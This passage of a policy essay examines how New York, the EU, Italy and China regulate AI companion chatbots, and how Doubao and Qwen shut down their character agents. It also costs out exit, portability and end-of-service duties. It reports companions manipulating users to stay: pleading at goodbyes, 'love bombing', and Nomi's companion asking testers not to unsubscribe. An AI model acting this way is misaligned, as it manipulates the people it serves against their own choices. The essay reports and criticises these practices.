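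New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since November 2025. Operators need a protocol for suicidal users. They must also tell every user, at the start of a conversation and every three hours thereafter, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Because a companion must meet all three parts of the definition that Rijo describes, a company could escape the law by removing only the unprompted questions about feelings. Most companies probably won't do this, because the reminder is so easy to add.

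### European law and the cases against Replika

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025, though the Act doesn't mention companions by name. An AI system may not use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

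The threshold of significant harm is hard to meet. A plea that keeps someone for another 26 seconds doesn't meet it, so a regulator would have to show that many such pleas harmed someone over months. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, although a regulator might argue that it is part of a person's social situation. A cautious company could keep each tactic mild and carry on much as before.

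Italy's data protection authority has gone further against Replika than any other regulator. Its 2023 order led Replika's maker, Luka, to remove erotic role-play, and in April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no working age checks, although the company said it excluded minors. Luka could correct both faults without making Replika less engaging for adults.

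In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and other advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika. Knox and colleagues cite their complaint for its account of "love bombing", in which a companion overwhelms a new user with declarations of love and need. The complaint is much closer to the incentive problem than the Italian case is, but it doesn't oblige the FTC to act. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, but not Replika's maker, Luka, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots.

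### China's rules on human-like AI

China's government has regulated engagement most directly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), five government bodies published the Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, to take effect on July 15. The measures, translated in full into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

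Article 8 bans flattering users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 bars companies from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Article 19 requires a service to stop when the user asks to leave, and bars it from prolonging the exchange to obstruct them. A companion that answered a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing" would probably break that rule.

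Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must let every user copy and delete past chats, and they may not share chats with third parties without consent unless another law allows it. They must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, when new technology changes it significantly, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The rule on new technology could make personas a little more durable, because a provider that switches to a very different base model may need a new assessment.

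| Law | Reminders | Limit on keeping adults engaged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Every three hours, for known minors | None | At least $1,000 per violation, through private lawsuits |
| New York, Article 47 | Every three hours, for everyone | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 5 | None | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
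| China, Interim Measures | Every two hours, for everyone | No inducing dependence, no obstructing exit | Up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service |

The Chinese fines, which apply where no other law sets a penalty, are under $30,000. Companies have more to fear from being ordered to close or removed from app stores, which must check that a companion app has completed its assessment. Officials want companies to change what they compete on. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes the law professor Chen Liang, who expects the rules to move companies beyond maximizing immersion and engagement.

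A company might respond that way if it could tell what the rules allowed. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the Measures for imprecise definitions and for leaving unclear who is responsible. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would matter to the many companion companies that rent a base model.

### How Doubao and Qwen complied

Two of China's largest AI apps complied by closing the feature. On July 3, ByteDance's Doubao told users that its agents, the characters they had created or adopted, would go offline on July 15. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen announced its own shutdown a day later. Qwen disabled human-like agents six days later, on July 10, and users lost the characters' settings and their past conversations with them. Tencent had already removed a similar feature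 from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

The government had given companies 96 days to prepare. Doubao gave its users twelve.

Nobody has published a count of the characters lost. Doubao had more than eight million agents and 26 million monthly users in May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). By June 2026 it had 382 million users, though many of them surely never used an agent.

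Doubao kept users' data until October 15 and offered to move characters to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app, but the memory of past conversations could not move with them. 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), republished from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, describes a user with tens of thousands of messages who would have had to select them one by one because Doubao had no bulk export. 姜 reports that people who rebuilt their characters elsewhere found that the voice, reasoning and memory were all different.

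Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Some users deleted the apps in protest, and others organized calls to the companies and the authorities.

Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen who had based her agent on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She described her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past, which is what the Measures are meant to prevent. But when the agent disappeared, she joined a group defending users' rights, tried Maoxiang, and paid to build another copy of her ex on a different platform. She would pay to have the original back. By the time she spoke to reporters, closing the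 service hadn't ended her dependence, and it had added grief.

### Why closing was the cheapest response

Doubao told users only that it was adjusting its product. A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause and that closing every agent was the cheapest way overall to avoid the risk. Users had made too many characters for the company to review them all. Keeping only the practical agents would not have been safe either, because some people had drawn language-practice agents into romances.

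Weak revenue made the decision easier. In Ma and Zhang (2026), *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, the analyst Liu Dingding also mentions a wish to invest less in businesses with limited commercial prospects. A company that earned more from companions might therefore have kept them running under the same rules, and there is some evidence of this. MiniMax, whose companion app Xingye had about 300,000 daily users in May, told the Economic Observer that it had a compliance plan and did not intend to make major changes.

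The rule was meant to limit dependence, but the companies that left ran general assistants and earned little from companionship, while the dedicated apps, which depend on repeat use, stayed. When one Doubao user tried Maoxiang, it cut off her conversation after 15 or 20 minutes because her "energy" had run out. She could wait, watch advertisements or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. She gave up on it, but anyone who stayed had moved from a free feature to an app with a stronger incentive to keep them.

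The Measures also create much more legal risk for a company that harms dependent users by keeping a companion running than for one that harms them by shutting it down. Keeping it running can lead to an investigation, a closure order and a fine, whereas Article 20 requires a company that shuts one down only to tell users beforehand, with no minimum notice period, or promptly afterwards if advance notice isn't possible. The legal risk of serving users rises with their attachment, while the legal burden of leaving them stays near zero. We should therefore expect a profit-seeking company with a small companion business to close it.

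The rule's aims did not require this. The government could have let companies stop taking new users in July and serve existing adult users for another year under the new limits on manipulation. It could also have required companies to provide a usable export before closing. Either would have cost companies something, but the cost would have been tied directly to users' sudden loss.

### Making it easier to leave

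In the United States, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have made leaving a subscription as easy as joining, but a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required step. An older statute still requires online sellers to offer "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. In the European Union, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal button since June 2026, but the button is for backing out of a new contract, a right that generally lasts fourteen days.

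If an easier exit raises monthly churn from 10% to 12%, the subscriber from the earlier example, who brings in $6 a month, is worth $50 instead of $60. The company then needs 20% more sign-ups to make up the difference. It might get them, since automatic renewal deterred more than a third of potential subscribers in the newspaper experiment, and people may be more willing to try a companion they know they can drop.

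None of these rules was written for a product that can ask the customer to stay. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi's companion that they were going to unsubscribe, it asked them not to. A rule for companions could require cancellation to happen on an ordinary screen, with no message from the character until the cancellation is complete. Companies would then put more effort into keeping users before they reach that screen, which is one reason to combine the rule with limits on what a companion can do when a user says goodbye.

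Data portability addresses the other barriers to leaving. Article 20 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people receive the data they have "provided" to a company in a machine-readable format, and have it sent to another company where that is technically feasible. European regulators interpret this to include data that a service observes about someone but not what it infers. A user could therefore claim their own messages, but probably not the companion's stored impressions of them, which may affect its behavior just as much. China's right to copy chats covers the whole conversation but sets no format, and Doubao's message-by-message copying suggests that companies may try to do very little to comply.

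An export that let another provider rebuild a persona would have to contain:

- every conversation, with dates and both sides of the exchange
- stored memories, with a mark on those that the system inferred and the user never confirmed
- the character description the user wrote, and a plain account of what the hidden instructions add to it
- the name and version of each base model the persona has used, and when it changed
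- the voice and other settings, with the rights to reuse them where the provider can grant those
- a few dozen replies the user has chosen as typical, so that a new provider can test whether its version sounds right

No portability law includes the last item, but it would be easy to add and would help most with the part that chat logs preserve worst. Even with it, a user might not recognize the result.

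As in the earlier example of an export tool, a company under this kind of rule would give new users smaller discounts and compete on what the export leaves out.

### Limits on changing a persona

The EU's repair directive, which member states had to apply from July 31, 2026, requires manufacturers to repair certain products at a reasonable price after the guarantee has expired. Manufacturers may not use software to block repairs unless they have a legitimate reason. The covered products include washing machines, phones and tablets, but not companion robots. Companion apps aren't covered either, because they aren't physical products.

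The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers digital services that people get in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data, so it can apply to free companions. A provider may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working properly only if the contract gives a valid reason. The provider can't charge extra for the change and must tell the user about it clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the provider must give reasonable advance notice, and the user can cancel without charge within thirty days. This right to cancel doesn't apply if the provider lets the user keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

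That last option would be valuable for a persona. A company that moved a subscriber to a cheaper, colder base model would have to keep the old one available or let the subscriber end the contract. But most subscribers can already cancel, and the right to cancel does little for someone who wants their companion back. A company can also list broad reasons in its terms, describe each change as an improvement and split a large change into several small ones. To catch gradual changes, a regulator would have to compare the current persona with the one the user signed up for, not with last month's version.

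Since 2025, a narrower California law has barred sellers of digital goods from using words such as "buy" unless they make clear that the customer is getting a license, with its restrictions. The law exempts subscriptions, so it matters mainly for one-off companion purchases. Sellers can comply most cheaply by changing the wording on the button, which at least reduces the number of customers who pay $20 for a voice expecting to keep it.

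### Duties at the end of service

No companion law covered here gives users a minimum notice period or a right to continued access. The main proposals differ widely in cost and in whom they would help.

| Duty | Cost to the company | Safety risk | Likely effect on price and entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety days' notice | Running costs while subscribers leave | A dangerous persona stays available unless the rule has an exception | Small, except for a company already out of cash |
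| Refunds | The unused part of each prepayment | Very little | Fewer lifetime plans; monthly prices hardly change |
| Export | Building one tool and maintaining it | Private chats could leak from wherever the user stores them | Higher introductory prices, lower later ones; easier entry |
| Escrow of the model | Deposit fees now and running costs later | Low if the new operator keeps the filters | Modest for companies that own a model; those that rent one have little to deposit |
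| Release of weights | Loss of a trade secret | High, and impossible to reverse | Owners of valuable models may avoid the companion market |
| Consent before a sale of chats | A lower price in bankruptcy | Reduces the risk of misuse | Investors and lenders recover less, so raising money gets slightly harder |

A refund rule removes the financial motive to close a service early only if the refund at least matches the cost of the service still owed. Suppose a company sells a lifetime plan for $120 and spends $4 a month on the user. If it closes the service, it must refund part of the price, and that part shrinks evenly to zero over five years. After 30 months the refund would be $60, while serving the user for the remaining 30 months would cost $120, so closing would still be cheaper.

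Under escrow, a third party would hold the weights, instructions and memory software and hand them to a new operator if the provider closed. Storing them is cheap, but they are of no use until someone pays to run them. Knox and colleagues suggest contracts that oblige a failing company to open its code. This avoids the need for a successor but leaves users to run the software themselves.

Releasing the weights would give users the most control, but it would also create the greatest risk for other people. Nobody could correct a released persona that encouraged self-harm, and anyone could remove its filters. Users of a companion built on an already public model mostly need the character description and the memories, so they would gain little from a rule requiring release. For a companion built on a large laboratory's model, the safety case against compulsory release is strong, and access through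 another operator would meet most of the same need.

Chats need protection because a company's promises may not outlast it. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports the states' complaint that the company had promised never to sell the data it was now auctioning. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can approve a sale of personal data that would break the company's privacy policy after appointing an independent privacy expert and holding a hearing, unless someone shows that the sale would violate other law. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions for any buyer. The draft contract for bidders contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

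A better default would be to let each user decide whether their data goes to a new owner when the company is sold. Users who agreed would keep their characters' memories, and the rest would have a few months to export their chats before the company deleted them. Buyers would pay less for a platform if many of its users never answered, and some sales could fall through as a result. The rule would also give companies less reason to store intimate conversations they don't need.

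### A twelve-month duty for two companies

A law could require any company that retires a persona to keep it running for existing users, unchanged and at the same price, for twelve months.

A small companion company has 10,000 subscribers at $10 a month and earns $6 a month on each before fixed costs. Reserved servers and a minimal safety and support team cost it $60,000 a month, which those subscribers just cover. After it announces that it is closing, no new users join and 10% of the remaining subscribers leave each month. Over the next year it earns about $431,000 before fixed costs, which total $720,000.

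A large laboratory has 20 million subscribers at $20 a month. Half a million of them use an old persona, which costs $1 million a month to run separately. Most would accept the new one, but 5%, or 25,000 people, would leave. Keeping the old persona would preserve the margin on those 25,000 subscribers, again $6 a month each, or $1.8 million if they all stay for the year.

| | Small company | Large laboratory |
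|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the persona for a year | $720,000 | $12 million |
| Margin that this preserves | $431,000 | $1.8 million |
| Net cost of the duty | $289,000 | $10.2 million |
| Share of one year's revenue | 24% | 0.2% |
| Addition to each subscriber's monthly price | 80 cents, if collected over the three years before closing | 4 cents, if it retires one persona a year |

The laboratory would pay 35 times as much as the small company but could easily afford it. The small company would have to find the money when it had none, and if nothing had been set aside, its users would lose their companions and be left with a claim in bankruptcy court. The law could prevent this by requiring companies to set the money aside in advance, but a start-up with 1,000 subscribers would then face a shortfall of about $677,000, or $677 per subscriber, and would probably never open. Users would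 have fewer companies to choose from, and the remaining companies would be under less pressure to treat them well.

Knox and colleagues also suggest insurance, which would spread the cost. If one small company in ten closed each year, the expected cost would be about 24 cents per subscriber a month, before the insurer's own expenses. Insurers would charge shaky companies more, which would give customers useful information but shut some of those companies out.

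If the duty lasted only three months, the small company's shortfall would be $17,400, because most subscribers would still be paying. That is 6% of the cost of the full year. A shorter duty also loses little, since three months is long enough to export a persona, look for another provider and say goodbye. It would make sense to require ninety days and a good export from every company, and twelve months only from those above a certain size.

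Some companies couldn't guarantee even ninety days. A company that rents its base model can't keep a persona unchanged once the supplier retires that model, and Anthropic, for example, promises only 60 days' notice. The duty would have to extend to suppliers, or allow the company to substitute the closest available model.

Companies would also look for ways around any such duty. A company that never gave its personas version numbers could claim that it had only updated them, not retired any. Another could keep the service open but let it get so slow that users left. The law would need to define retirement by what users lose, such as access to a model or its memory. It should also make an exception for a persona that is causing harm, but with limits, because companies could otherwise call any closure a safety measure.

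### Strict rules and the comfort they remove

One argument for strict rules is that mild ones are weak. Telling people that a companion is artificial does little for those who already know it and are attached anyway. The heaviest users may also be the least able to protect themselves. 姜 describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those who used it mainly for companionship, talked to it more intensively and confided more in it tended to have lower well-being, particularly if they had few people around them. The study can't show that the companion was the cause, since unhappy people may seek one out. But while regulators wait for proof, companies will keep refining their products. The case for strict rules is stronger for minors, who can't be expected to foresee their own attachment.

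Some people, though, found real comfort in a companion. The Economic Observer interviewed Ruirui, a student about to start her last year of high school, whose classmates had insulted her for a condition affecting her legs. She had talked to one character for more than 200 days and had instructed it never to look down on her. When she mentioned her legs, it described taking her abroad and pushing her along to see the sunset. If she is under 18, the Measures would forbid anyone to offer her a virtual partner, even one that did her good. A lawmaker can reasonably accept that harm to protect other teenagers, but should provide something for the students who lose by it.

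Adults also object that the choice should be theirs. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that she would prefer better regulation of platforms to outright bans. She wants users to have ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters.

Lawmakers can be strict about companions that ignore a goodbye, plead with users who try to cancel or train on whatever keeps people typing, because hardly anyone's comfort depends on those practices. A ban on inducing dependence is much harder to apply, because the same memory and warmth can comfort one person and make another dependent. If lawmakers adopt one anyway, they should settle what happens to existing users before it takes effect. Otherwise companies will decide, as they did when Qwen's users got six days to prepare.
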